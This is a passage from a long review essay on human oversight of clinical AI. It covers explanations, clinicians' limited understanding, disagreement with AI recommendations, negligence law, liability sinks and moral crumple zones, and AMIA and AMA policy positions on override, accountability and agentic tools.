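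This result is old for AI research, and it comes from written cases rather than a hospital ward. A heat map also explains little, since it shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output but not how. Current systems can give reasons in prose, which may be easier to check but may also be more persuasive when wrong. The experiment varied only the heat map, so it can't show whether a plain warning, such as "unreliable in very old patients", would have worked better.

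### How much clinicians can be expected to understand

Even a good explanation is useful only to someone who can follow it. In *Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation* (2024), the anthropologist Roanne van Voorst argues that hospitals and regulators expect too much of clinicians in this respect. Her commentary draws on roundtables with 121 doctors and nurses who work with algorithms and 35 ethicists and software engineers, part of a larger project that includes fieldwork in hospitals in six countries.

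Participants repeatedly complained that they were expected to understand algorithms well enough to supervise them. Van Voorst points out that doctors and nurses spend years learning medicine, and that a few short courses will not make them experts in computation. One round of training would not be enough either, because the systems keep changing. A Dutch professor of cardiology told her that colleagues attend the training to tick a box while thinking about their next patient.

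Overseers are short of time to check AI output as well as time to train. Hospitals often adopt AI hoping to save time, which leaves clinicians less time to examine its output. Van Voorst cites a study of judges who were supposed to read each case file and compare their own conclusion with the software's. Under pressure, they often followed the software without reading the file separately.

She also worries that while an experienced doctor can check the machine's output against her own impression of a patient, a younger one who has spent less time learning to examine people may have little to compare it with.

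The commentary does not report how many participants held each view, so it is better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are. It also argues mainly against the demanding standard that clinicians should understand the algorithm. Someone can reject that standard and still hold that oversight consists in access to information.

### When an opaque system disagrees

A clinician most needs information when an AI system contradicts her. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, discuss a hypothetical case in which a 75-year-old with a history of bleeding and kidney disease has a small blood clot in the lung. A well-tested AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but Dr Parker, an experienced doctor, would rather give no drug and watch the patient closely. Clinical guidelines don't settle which option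 is better.

Pozzi and colleagues criticise three general rules for such cases:

- **Defer to the system.** This gives the software the standing of an expert because of its performance, although it may lack things the doctor knows. Here, the patient has told Dr Parker about bad experiences with blood thinners.
- **Overrule the system.** Official guidance says that humans must be able to do this but rarely says when they should, so a doctor might reject a reliable system simply because she dislikes algorithms.
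- **Ask a second doctor.** This takes time that a patient with a clot may not have, and the second doctor may suggest a third treatment. It also treats agreement between doctor and machine as safe, when both could be wrong.

As a warning about overruling, they cite the 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, an English theme park, where a person overrode a computerised safety system and five people were seriously injured. They acknowledge that comparable medical cases are poorly documented.

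In their view, any of the three responses may be right in a given case. Dr Parker should first work out what the disagreement is about. The system may have had only the scan, or it may have had the same facts as Dr Parker but given less weight to the risk of bleeding. The disagreement may also be over which danger matters more, which is partly for the patient to decide. After thinking this through, Dr Parker might choose a short course of blood thinners, which neither accepts nor rejects the recommendation.

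This supports the information answer well, because Dr Parker cannot tell which disagreement she is having unless she knows what data the system used, and the power to overrule it would not give her that knowledge. But the proposal's authors object to someone else's proposal, getting a second opinion, because it takes too long in an emergency, and a careful inquiry into the sources of a disagreement takes time too. They also advise against any standard protocol, so a doctor with ten minutes to decide is left largely on her own.

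### Error rates and limits, not inner workings

Clinicians already rely on many things they can't explain. A doctor can use a blood test without knowing its chemistry, provided she knows how often it gives a false positive and for which patients its results are misleading. Supporters of the view that oversight consists in access to information can argue that a doctor can use AI on the same terms. If they do, the evidence against heat maps and short courses does not count against their view.

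Van Voorst leans this way. She endorses an argument by Ghassemi and colleagues that current methods cannot reliably explain individual outputs, and that rigorously testing a model, including on data from elsewhere, more directly achieves what people want from explanations. Pozzi and colleagues likewise point to "reliability indicators", which are ways to judge whether a user has good reason to believe an output without examining the model's inner workings. They add that explanations can make a recommendation look better justified than it is.

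A tool's track record can change how a sensible nurse responds to its alerts. Most alerts from the older sepsis tool that Shashikumar and colleagues tested were false, while most from the newer one were right, so it helps a nurse to know which version she has.

An overall error rate is not enough, though. The nurse in the arithmetic above could know that 20% of her alerts are right without knowing which ones. It would help her to know where the errors cluster, for instance in patients with kidney disease, and whether this particular score rests on missing or doubtful data. Dr Parker likewise could not tell from a good average record whether the system had taken the patient's bleeding into account. The FDA's list covers both needs, since it includes validation results in different groups of patients and gaps in the individual patient's data.

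One of van Voorst's participants, a professor of AI ethics, asked whether a weather forecaster understands the algorithm behind the forecast. The forecaster presumably doesn't, but finds out the next day whether it rained, and so learns how far to trust the algorithm. A nurse who dismisses an alert and then goes off shift may never hear what happened to the patient. Someone else has to collect the outcomes, work out the error rates and keep them up to date as the software and the patients change.

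She cannot check those figures herself, so she depends on the developer and the hospital to get them right. From 28 December, federal certification will no longer require developers of record software to supply them. Hospitals that want the figures will have to require them by contract or do the measuring themselves.

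## The case that oversight consists in accountability

A nurse has more reason to trust a published error rate if the people who measured it must answer for their mistakes. The accountability answer extends this idea to every decision involving software, holding that oversight consists in some person or institution having to answer for the outcome.

Part of the argument is that someone must be able to answer for harm after it occurs. A patient who received the wrong drug will want to know why and may need compensation. Software cannot testify or pay damages, so the patient and the court need a person or a company that can.

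Accountability also affects how people act before they have to explain a decision. A doctor who expects to explain hers has a reason to examine the patient before accepting a recommendation, to record why she accepted it, and to correct a mistake before somebody else finds it. Neither the power to override nor validation statistics give her that reason. Australia's Robodebt staff had the power and the understanding to stop a wrong notice, but their targets gave them little reason to do so.

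Supporters of this view disagree about who should be held accountable. Some say the individual clinician, and others say the institutions around her: the manufacturer that built the tool, the hospital that bought it and the regulator that allowed it.

### What negligence law expects of a clinician

English negligence law shows how individual accountability works. A patient who sues a doctor must prove that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor and that this probably caused the harm. A bad outcome is not enough. Under *Bolam*, a 1957 case about electroconvulsive therapy, a doctor is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. *Bolitho*, decided in 1997, added that this opinion must have a logical basis, so a court can reject a custom that new research or technology has made indefensible.

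Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that a doctor does not breach this duty merely by declining to defer to a machine that outperforms the average doctor. The machine may not outperform this particular doctor, and it may do badly on this particular patient, for example if she has a rare condition that hardly appears in the training data. A claimant would have to show that the machine's superiority was decisive in the case at hand, which is seldom possible.

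The point about the individual doctor fits poorly with the legal standard, which compares her with a reasonably competent colleague and generally ignores her experience. The point about the patient is stronger, because a reasonably competent colleague would also want to know whether the tool works on patients like this one.

Berz does think that a duty to follow AI advice could arise, on four conditions. Regulators must have approved the tool, and a body such as NICE, which issues guidance to the National Health Service (NHS), must have endorsed its use. The tool must also suit the patient, and the doctor must be able to understand, in clinical terms, why it produced this recommendation. Even then she may reject the advice, but general unease about algorithms would not be enough. She would need a reason such as a fact about the patient or a recognised limitation of the tool.

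The condition about understanding is hard to meet. Berz suggests techniques such as saliency maps, but heat maps of this kind did little to protect clinicians in the *JAMA* experiment. Berz also concedes that such aids can overwhelm a doctor instead of helping her.

A doctor can also be negligent for following the software. In one of Berz's examples, a tool for the early detection of brain tumours fails to flag one, the doctor orders no further tests, and the patient suffers irreversible harm. If NICE had recommended the tool, the doctor would start from a strong legal position, but she would weaken it by using the tool outside its intended purpose or on a kind of patient for whom it had not been validated. When the stakes are grave and she can see no rationale for the output, she may have a duty to check it by conventional means. If a physical examination or laboratory test independently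 supports the output, she can reasonably rely on it, however opaque the software is.

Courts can also hold missing records against the party that should have kept them. In *Keefe*, the court looked more favourably on a worker's evidence because the employer had failed to carry out mandatory noise assessments. In *Shawe-Lincoln*, the judge drew no adverse inference from a missing call log, because nobody had a duty to preserve it. Berz expects similar reasoning in AI cases, so a court may draw an adverse inference against a hospital that deletes outputs it should have kept. Once the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems apply, organisations that use these systems will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months.

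This fits the view that oversight consists in accountability. The legal test is whether the doctor had good reasons, so a doctor who examined the patient, weighed the advice and recorded her thinking has a defence whether or not she agreed with the machine. But Berz argues from legal doctrine, and jurors may be less even-handed.

### How jurors treat a doctor who disagrees with AI

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. They read about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality and now faced a lawsuit. In one case, the abnormality was a brain bleed:

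| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in each case. There is some reason to blame her more when the software was right, since she ignored its warning. But jurors can't judge whether ignoring it was reasonable unless they know how often the software raises false alarms.

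The same researchers then tested whether jurors would be less likely to fault her if she read the scan twice. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. When she read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, nearly 75% found that she had failed in her duty of care. When she had also read it before seeing the flag, 53% did. Jurors gave her credit for forming her own view first, even though she missed the bleed both times. This supports the claim that accountability encourages checking, because a radiologist who knows how jurors think has a reason to read the scan before seeing the AI's result. However, a second reading takes time, and AJMC (2026), a managed-care news outlet, notes that nobody yet knows whether it would protect her when the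 AI also misses the abnormality.

Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, points to a worse incentive. A radiologist who disagrees with the AI and turns out to be wrong can expect the disagreement to count against her in court, so it is safer for her to go along with it and order more tests. This causes the patient anxiety and adds to an expense that everyone shares. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor in a similar position, who judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst when the AI tool rates it highly suspicious. If she accepts the rating, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she risks a claim for delayed diagnosis if the tool was right.

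These experiments measured lay people's opinions of a written case, not how radiologists behave, and most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them. Still, the results suggest that a duty to answer can push a clinician towards agreeing with the software, which is the opposite of what people usually want from an overseer.

### Moving the burden to institutions

Price (2025), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, argues that the idea that the physician bears final responsibility fits modern medicine badly. American oversight of medical AI has a central layer, in which bodies such as the FDA set rules and review products, and a local layer, in which hospitals test products on site. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, Price objects that both layers end up relying on the clinician. The FDA expects her to review the basis for each recommendation,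 and a hospital without specialist staff expects her to catch any problems it could not test for.

A doctor is often badly placed to catch a model's errors. Price cites a model that detected pneumonia well on X-rays from the hospital where its developers built it, but failed at other hospitals. It had learned features of the first hospital's physical environment instead of signs of disease. A doctor looking at one X-ray would struggle to notice that, but a hospital could notice it by comparing the model's results across hundreds of patients.

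In an interview with the University of Michigan Law School, Price adds that a suitable clinician may not be available. Much of the promise of medical AI is in bringing care to places without specialists. A tool that does an ophthalmologist's work but needs an ophthalmologist to check every answer is no use to a clinic without one.

Price does not want to remove clinicians from the loop everywhere. While they remain in it, hospitals and regulators should tell them what their job is, because explaining a result kindly to a patient is different from checking that it is accurate. Hospitals should also train them and monitor how well they and the software perform together. In the longer term, Price wants regulators to test AI systems on the assumption that little expert supervision will be available, and experts to audit random samples of the systems' work.

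Liability could move in the same direction. Price and Cohen (2024), in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, propose making hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries that occur within them, without requiring patients to show that a particular doctor was at fault. A medical AI system can perform very differently from one hospital to the next, so the hospital is the natural place to adapt and monitor it. Price and Cohen's proposal requires that the hospital have the information it needs to do this. If a developer keeps that information secret, liability should shift to the developer. Some developers of autonomous diagnostic tools already accept liability.

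Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue in a *Lancet* viewpoint that current governance places responsibility on individuals and so obscures the role of institutions, according to the summary in Pakenham-Walsh's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026). The viewpoint proposes both institutional liability and community-owned bodies with authority to suspend harmful systems.

The institutional version also has weaknesses. Many small hospitals lack the staff and equipment to monitor software, as Price acknowledges, so telling them to answer for it may achieve little unless somebody else does the testing. Responsibility can also become so diffuse that nobody bears it, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the problem of many hands. If the manufacturer blames the hospital's data, the hospital blames the manufacturer's update, and the regulator says it approved an earlier version, the patient may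 get a worse explanation than a single named doctor would have given. That is a reason to decide in advance which institution answers for what, but it doesn't justify handing the whole burden back to the doctor.

### The moral crumple zone

The main objection to the view that oversight consists in accountability is that someone can be blamed for harm she could have done little to prevent. Taken literally, the view allows a hospital to establish oversight by writing a name on a form. When something goes wrong, the named person explains herself and suffers the consequences, but the software keeps running and the next patient is no safer.

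*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gave this problem its best-known name. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Operators thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. They had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank and relied on a misleading reading. Managers had also ignored a recurring fault in the plant's filters. Early headlines nevertheless attributed the accident to human error.

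Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the automation handed primary control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and neither pilot could tell from the controls what the other was doing. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but American news reports focused on the pilots.

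The mechanism depends partly on how regulators divide up the system. Under American certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. A decades-old federal rule also makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, although software now does most of the flying. Long stretches of automated flight leave pilots less alert and less practised when they have to step in.

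A person in a crumple zone may be partly to blame. In the Uber crash in Arizona, the safety driver was looking away from the road. But Uber's software had also failed to recognise the pedestrian, and its self-driving mode disabled the Volvo's built-in safety features, which would probably have stopped the car. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was likely not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver.

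Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 to give several patients massive overdoses, and the press and the lawsuits focused on the machine and its manufacturer. Elish points out that inquiries had begun months before the story became public, and that the technicians had almost no way of knowing anything was wrong. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the operators knew there was a problem but lacked the information and authority to deal with it. The comparison suggests that a little knowledge and a nominal power to intervene can leave a person more exposed to blame than having neither. A nurse who sees an unexplained score and has a "dismiss" button is in roughly that position.

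Elish writes about how the American public and press assign blame, not about legal liability. The legal version of the problem arises in medicine.

### The clinician as liability sink

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, argue that clinicians may absorb legal liability for AI recommendations they had no part in making, as a heat sink absorbs unwanted heat from a machine.

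The argument depends on whom an injured patient in England would find it easiest to sue. NHS guidance says that a healthcare professional must take the final decision and may be legally accountable for it. A claim against that clinician is an ordinary negligence claim, which courts know how to handle. Even to recover money from the hospital through *vicarious liability*, under which an employer pays for an employee's wrongdoing, the patient must first establish that the clinician was at fault.

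Suing the software company is much harder. The patient has to identify a defect in an opaque product and prove that it caused the harm. When Lawton and colleagues wrote, the relevant statute, from 1987, appeared not to cover software supplied without hardware. It also covered only defects present when the product was supplied, not those introduced by later updates. The clinician could in principle ask the company to contribute to the damages, but she would have the same difficulty proving it liable, and its contract might exclude such claims.

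The patient could also sue the hospital directly, for instance over poor training, but that claim is harder to prove than one against the doctor. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, describe a case in which the hospital would deserve to be sued. A clinic buys an accurate and efficient tool, such as one for detecting sepsis, and makes its physicians "controllers" who approve or flag the output. Because reviewing is quicker than diagnosing, the clinic also gives them more patients, and soon they have time only to agree. If a patient is harmed, the physician's liability may shield both the manufacturer and the hospital that designed the workflow. Giorgetti and colleagues write that oversight in such a clinic mainly serves to identify someone to hold accountable.

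Employers often cover the financial cost of a serious error, but according to Lawton and colleagues, the clinicians involved can suffer depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress. Many recover partly by learning what went wrong, which is difficult when nobody can explain why the software made its recommendation. Clinicians may then decide to switch the software off.

The liability sink is a prediction from the structure of English law rather than a finding from a series of decided cases. Berz reads the same law as giving the doctor more protection, since following a tool that NICE has endorsed would usually count in her favour. The two accounts are compatible, because a doctor may have a good defence and still be the easiest person to sue.

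### Whether accountability depends on control and knowledge

Defenders of accountability can reply that accountability is misplaced in these cases. Responsibility should follow control and knowledge, so the people who shape the system and understand its faults should answer for them. Berz likewise recommends asking which party had material control over the risk and was best placed to monitor it. Lawton and colleagues suggest changing the software so that clinicians make the decision themselves. For example, instead of recommending insulin, a diabetes tool could show the likely results of each treatment for the doctor to discuss with the patient. They think clinicians should be more willing to accept liability for a decision they understood and were free to make.

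The reply is right about fairness, but if a person should answer only for what she could control and understand, then accountability depends on control and understanding and cannot replace them. The physician on the named-physician ward answers for doses she could not prevent, which by this standard she should not have to do. And if the review committee asked her why the patient received the antibiotic, she could say only that the score was high and that the nurse had to follow it.

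A defender of this view might point out that the law sometimes holds people responsible for things they did not do. A hospital, for example, can be vicariously liable for a nurse's mistake even if its managers did nothing wrong. The patient is compensated, but paying for harm is different from overseeing what caused it, and an insurer can pay for a house fire without having supervised the house. Liability leads to oversight only when the party that pays can act to prevent future accidents.

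Accountability therefore does not always require the power to override. A doctor can answer for one patient's treatment if she was free to disregard the software's advice. To answer for how a sepsis tool performs across its wards, a hospital needs the power to choose, adjust or withdraw the tool, but nobody there has to be able to replace an individual score.

Accountability's dependence on information is harder to avoid. Price and Cohen make this dependence explicit by moving liability away from hospitals that cannot get the facts they need. Even a bare duty to explain requires records of what the software produced and how the staff responded.

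Accountability still gives an overseer a motive, which Sterz and colleagues also require and which neither power nor information supplies. The mock-jury results suggest that this motive depends heavily on what she has to answer for. Agreeing with the software is safe if jurors judge her by whether it turned out to be right, but she has a reason to look at the scan if they judge her by whether she looked at it first and recorded her reasons.

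## What health professional bodies say

Professional bodies advise their members on using AI and lobby lawmakers about who should be accountable for it. Some of their documents are policies that a governing assembly has adopted, while others are staff guidance, drafts or signed opinion. According to *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026), a bulletin from the US health policy organisation KFF, recent professional guidance is voluntary, unlike state laws such as California's requirement that health facilities let clinicians keep their independent judgment.

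### AMIA's four loops

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), whose members work with health data and software, has drafted positions on decision support. AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* define human oversight as the process by which "a qualified individual or defined group of individuals oversees AI systems", without specifying what those individuals must be able to do. The definition cites Article 14 of the EU's AI Act but omits the powers to disregard, override, reverse and stop that Article 14 lists.

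Just below the definition, AMIA adds that people with the right knowledge and skills should make the final clinical choices, with AI as a support tool, and calls this key to effective and ethical adoption. AMIA therefore treats the freedom to decide against the software as a condition of using AI well, but does not clearly make it part of what oversight means.

AMIA also finds the phrase "human in the loop" too vague, and suggests four specific loops:

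- **Design loop.** Clinicians and patients help to design the software, and their feedback continues to shape it.
- **Clinical loop.** The software's output meets a decision about a patient. What matters is who prompts the tool, who interprets the output, how the screen presents it, and whether clinicians accept, modify or override it.
- **Governance loop.** Somebody decides which tools to deploy and where, what evidence to demand and which trade-offs to accept.
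- **Learning loop.** Somebody monitors the tool in use, audits its accuracy and fairness, manages updates and bears responsibility when the model changes.

With the San Diego sepsis alert, for example, the nurse who clicks "no infection suspected" is in the clinical loop. Setting the alert's threshold is a governance decision, and comparing the error rates of the old and new versions belongs to the learning loop.

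AMIA mentions overriding only in the clinical loop, where it treats whether clinicians override in practice as an open question. People in the governance loop can refuse or withdraw a tool, but they cannot change one patient's score.

AMIA credits the governance and learning loops to a 2026 article in *NEJM AI*. It also cites the article for the claims that "human in the loop" is poorly defined and that a human in the loop is an adequate safeguard only if people with relevant expertise have power at the right points in the system. Read literally, the footnote for the clinical loop refers to AMIA's own diagram. The design loop has no footnote, so it may be AMIA's addition.

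Counting design work as oversight would be a substantial extension, because oversight would then begin before the tool exists. The UK's data protection regulator does not count designing a system as human involvement in the system's decisions. Both positions can be right, since a doctor who helped design an alert has influenced every later score without taking part in any decision about a patient.

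### Why AMIA thinks a clinician's check is not enough

AMIA states that "clinician checks output" is not enough, because a clinician has limited information during any one encounter. It quotes van Voorst's complaint that hospitals expect clinicians to understand algorithms without having been trained to do so. It also cites its own 2021 position paper on adaptive decision support, which is software that keeps learning from new cases after a hospital installs it. Such software can become less accurate or more biased without any change that a nurse could see on the screen.

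Proper oversight, in AMIA's view, requires at least:

- transparency about the training data and the model's design;
- clear communication of the tool's intended use, limits and risks;
- agreed standards similar to drug labels, with indications and contraindications;
- clinical validation, monitoring after deployment, and updates that reflect what the monitoring finds;
- explanations and documentation that humans review, and not only a second AI.

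Every item on this list is either information or work that produces or uses information. No item gives anyone the power to reject an output. The protocol ward, where the nurse is well informed but has no say, could come close to satisfying the list.

But that ward would not meet another of AMIA's positions, that a person with relevant expertise should be "empowered to impact" all four loops. So AMIA does ask for causal power, in the broad sense of being able to make a difference, but it doesn't include that power in its minimum or define it as the ability to override.

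AMIA also uses "oversight" for arrangements outside direct clinical care. It describes the Medicare App Library as a promising model of "meaningful human oversight" because independent reviewers assess each app's privacy, security, clinical evidence and usability. The reviewers do not approve each answer an app gives a patient. AMIA's usage therefore conflicts with the view that oversight always requires the power to replace an individual output.

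AMIA's treatment of risk is less convincing. It holds that riskier tools need more oversight, but also that a tool's risk depends on how closely humans supervise it. Decision support that passes through a clinician therefore counts as lower risk. If the clinician clicks through every alert, her presence lowers the tool's risk category without making the patient safer, a problem AMIA itself describes elsewhere in the document. It recommends that policymakers not rely solely on clinicians or on industry, and says hospitals need governance bodies with authority over AI.

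Accountability is the least developed part of AMIA's positions. AMIA wants "organizational accountability", and its diagram, *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*, assigns responsibility to humans without specifying which ones. AMIA asks policymakers to clarify liability after studying how people and AI share the work of caring for patients. A nurse could not tell from these positions whether she, her doctor or her hospital would be accountable for a missed case of sepsis.

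Each part of the document ends with a statement labelled "AMIA policy position", but the document's title calls these positions "proposed". So they are better evidence of what AMIA's drafters want than of what the association has agreed.

### The AMA's standing policy

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American doctors' organisation, had adopted an explicit override requirement by March 2026. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a proposal to one of the AMA's sections, reprints the policy. The policy calls for "qualified human intervention points" in clinical decisions that AI influences. Under the policy, with few exceptions, there should generally be a qualified human in the loop who is "capable of intervening or overriding the output of an AI model".

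The policy's phrase "intervening or overriding" would cover a doctor who can stop a treatment but cannot change the software's output. The qualifiers "with few exceptions" and "generally" also allow for cases with no such doctor, which the policy does not list.

The policy is much stricter about who qualifies. A qualified human is a licensed physician with the training to provide the same service without AI. A nurse who dismisses a sepsis alert does not meet this definition, however experienced she is, so the San Diego arrangement would satisfy the policy only when she calls a doctor. The AMA might reply that a nurse's response to an alert isn't the kind of medical decision it meant. AMIA's definition is broader, since a "qualified individual or defined group" could be a nurse, a pharmacist or a committee.

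The same policy calls for developers to disclose a tool's regulatory status, intended patients, limitations, training data, validation, and performance at similar institutions before anyone buys or uses it. Under the policy, doctors and hospitals should think carefully about using a tool whose developer withholds this information. The AMA wants disclosure so that the purchaser or physician can evaluate the tool, which is close to the FDA's reason for wanting a reviewable basis.

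On accountability, the AMA would place liability on whoever is best positioned to know a system's risks and to avert harm. Three applications are more specific:

- If someone mandates the use of an AI system and the mandate prevents others from reducing the risk, that person or organisation must bear all the applicable liability.
- Developers of autonomous tools for screening, diagnosis or treatment must accept liability for harm that arises directly from system failure or misdiagnosis.
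- A party that imposes or enforces a gag clause, which stops users from disclosing flaws or patient harm, assumes liability for any harm.

Under the rule about mandates, the hospital would be liable for the needless antibiotic on the protocol ward. Liability alone would not make the hospital an overseer.

The AMA also says that doctors should not be liable for an AI tool's performance if they neither know nor have reason to know of concerns about its quality or safety. This gives doctors an incentive, presumably unintended, not to read the validation data carefully, because reading it may give them a reason to know. The incentive is weaker if courts decide that a doctor who didn't read the data still had "reason to know" because a competent doctor would have read it.

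### What the AMA added in June and August

In June 2026, the AMA's House of Delegates, its policymaking assembly, adopted several further policies. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) reports that the AMA will promote transparency and explainability so that doctors have "sufficient information to make sound clinical decisions" when they use decision support. Depending on the tool, this information may include the source of the data and a grade for the strength of the medical evidence. The AMA plans to develop standards with specialty societies, regulators and developers, so what counts as sufficient has yet to be decided.

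AMA delegates also set terms for autonomous and semiautonomous tools. These tools must work within the physician-led team and have transparent, auditable data on safety and efficacy, and the treating physician must direct their use. The policy originated with Texas doctors, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*.

Someone can direct a tool without being able to override it. Suppose a doctor authorises software to renew a patient's blood pressure prescription for a year, within limits she has chosen. She has directed the tool, but she may learn about a particular renewal only after the patient has taken the pills. She can still stop future renewals, but it is too late to stop that one.

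The example is close to current practice. Tyroch's proposal describes a pilot in Utah in which the company Doctronic gained authority for its AI to renew prescriptions independently. Tyroch wanted the AMA to draft model legislation declaring that AI will not substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care. The June policy is more permissive, because it accepts that autonomous tools may diagnose or prescribe under a treating physician's direction. Yet in its press release on the June meeting, the AMA said AI should be an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker". The two positions could be reconciled if the software may carry out a task on its own but only a physician may decide to give it the task.

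The AMA's policy on insurers is more demanding than its policy on clinical tools and leaves less to interpretation. It opposes letting autonomous or semiautonomous AI replace physician review in coverage decisions. When an insurer uses AI to refuse payment for care, the AMA wants the doctor and patient to receive the clinical logic, the evidence behind it and the tool's version history. It also wants audits at least once a year, and again after any material change to the model, its training data or the relevant clinical guidelines.

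In August, the AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) described what should remain constant as doctors' tasks change. Physicians keep responsibility for clinical judgment, step in when technology fails an individual patient, and help to define "where human oversight remains essential". The framework doesn't specify where that is. *Defining the role of the physician in the digital and AI era*, from the Digital Medicine Society, a professional group for digital health, describes active disagreement about which tasks should stay physician-led.

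### Authority that software can earn

On 13 October 2026, the AMA released a framework for agentic AI, meaning software that carries out clinical tasks as well as advising on them. According to a legal summary by Aarathi Kallur, its central principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". A hospital or practice should work through four subjects:

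1. **Function.** What the software does, for which patients and in what setting.
2. **Evidence and risk.** How well it performs, how certain its results are, and what happens if it fails.
3. **Authority and oversight.** What it may do, and what human or institutional oversight makes that safe.
4. **Accountability.** Who answers for its risks and outcomes, given each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

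The hospital should review the evidence and the software's authority as monitoring produces new results. For example, a sepsis agent might start by suggesting blood tests. If its suggestions proved reliable, the hospital could let it order the tests itself while a committee monitored its performance. The hospital could withdraw that authority if performance declined.

The October framework treats override differently from the AMA's standing policy, in which a physician in the loop is the normal arrangement. Under the framework, the amount of oversight depends on the evidence, and that oversight may be "institutional". A committee reviewing last month's blood tests can change what the agent does next month, but it cannot cancel an order before the nurse draws the blood.

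The framework does not state that such an arrangement would be acceptable. KFF notes that the framework sets no requirements for physicians or developers, and that the AMA intends its questions to guide later work on liability, licensure and regulation.

Like Berz, the AMA ties accountability to control over the risk, an idea it applied in a liability framework on 29 October. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the framework divides responsibility between physicians, developers and health systems. It also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, contract terms that can make a customer cover a vendor's losses. According to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, the framework rests on the argument that patients are safe only if every party answers for its own part. Contract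 terms matter because, as Lawton and colleagues found in English law, a clinician who tries to recover damages from a software company may find that its contract excludes the claim.

### Protection for doctors who say no

The AMA's House of Delegates took up liability again on 9 November. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA will seek laws protecting physicians from liability for not using an AI tool or for rejecting its advice. The AMA also wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable, instead of the physician, if a defective clinical AI product harms a patient. *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) connects the campaign to autonomous AI taking on important medical tasks with less direct oversight.

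The protection for declining AI advice makes sense as a way to defend the freedom to disregard it, because mock jurors harshly judged a radiologist who missed what the AI had found.

The rule about defective products may not cover harm from the software's ordinary errors. Most of the San Diego alerts were false because the hospital chose a sensitive threshold, not because the software was broken. A patient who has a bad reaction to an antibiotic given after an ordinary false alarm may have no defect to point to. The same is true of a patient whose sepsis the software missed, if it misses about as many cases as its developer said it would. Someone other than the vendor would have to be responsible for those cases, and in many of them the obvious candidates are the doctor who acted on the output and the hospital that set the threshold.

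### Whether the AMA's positions fit together

For software that only gives advice, health professional bodies mostly say that human oversight requires the ability to override. They treat three conditions as necessary: the doctor has enough information to judge the recommendation, she is free to reject it, and other parties are responsible for faults she could not have known about.

The November protection is one of two places where the fit is worse. Under the October framework, accountability depends on control and knowledge. A well-informed doctor who rejects good advice has both, so she would seem to be the person who should answer for the result. If the law protected her completely, she could ignore a reliable sepsis alert because she dislikes algorithms, and the patient's family would have no claim against her.

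A narrower reading removes most of the conflict. Under it, rejecting an AI recommendation would not in itself be negligent, but the doctor would still be liable if she also failed to examine the patient. Berz thinks English law already works much like this. Legislators would need to choose between this version, which protects doctors' judgment, and the broader one, which also protects carelessness.

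The other difficulty is keeping a physician in the loop. If a hospital committee can provide the oversight an agent needs, the qualified human that the standing policy calls for will not always be there to override it. The AMA could count proven agents among the policy's "few exceptions". That works while such agents are few, but if they come to handle much routine care, the exceptions will cover more of medicine than the rule.

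The AMA's way of making decisions may explain some of this. Delegates adopted the June and November policies at meetings, where a resolution can come from one state's doctors. The October framework is a set of questions for organisations that want to use agents. Different people wrote these documents for different purposes, and nobody had to produce a single definition of oversight.

Licensing may force a decision on whether oversight requires the ability to override. In June, delegates asked the AMA to study the regulation and licensure of autonomous AI. By November it had reached one firm conclusion, discussed in its *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, that AI cannot hold a physician's licence. The related press release, *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor*, distinguishes tools that support healthcare from the practice of medicine.

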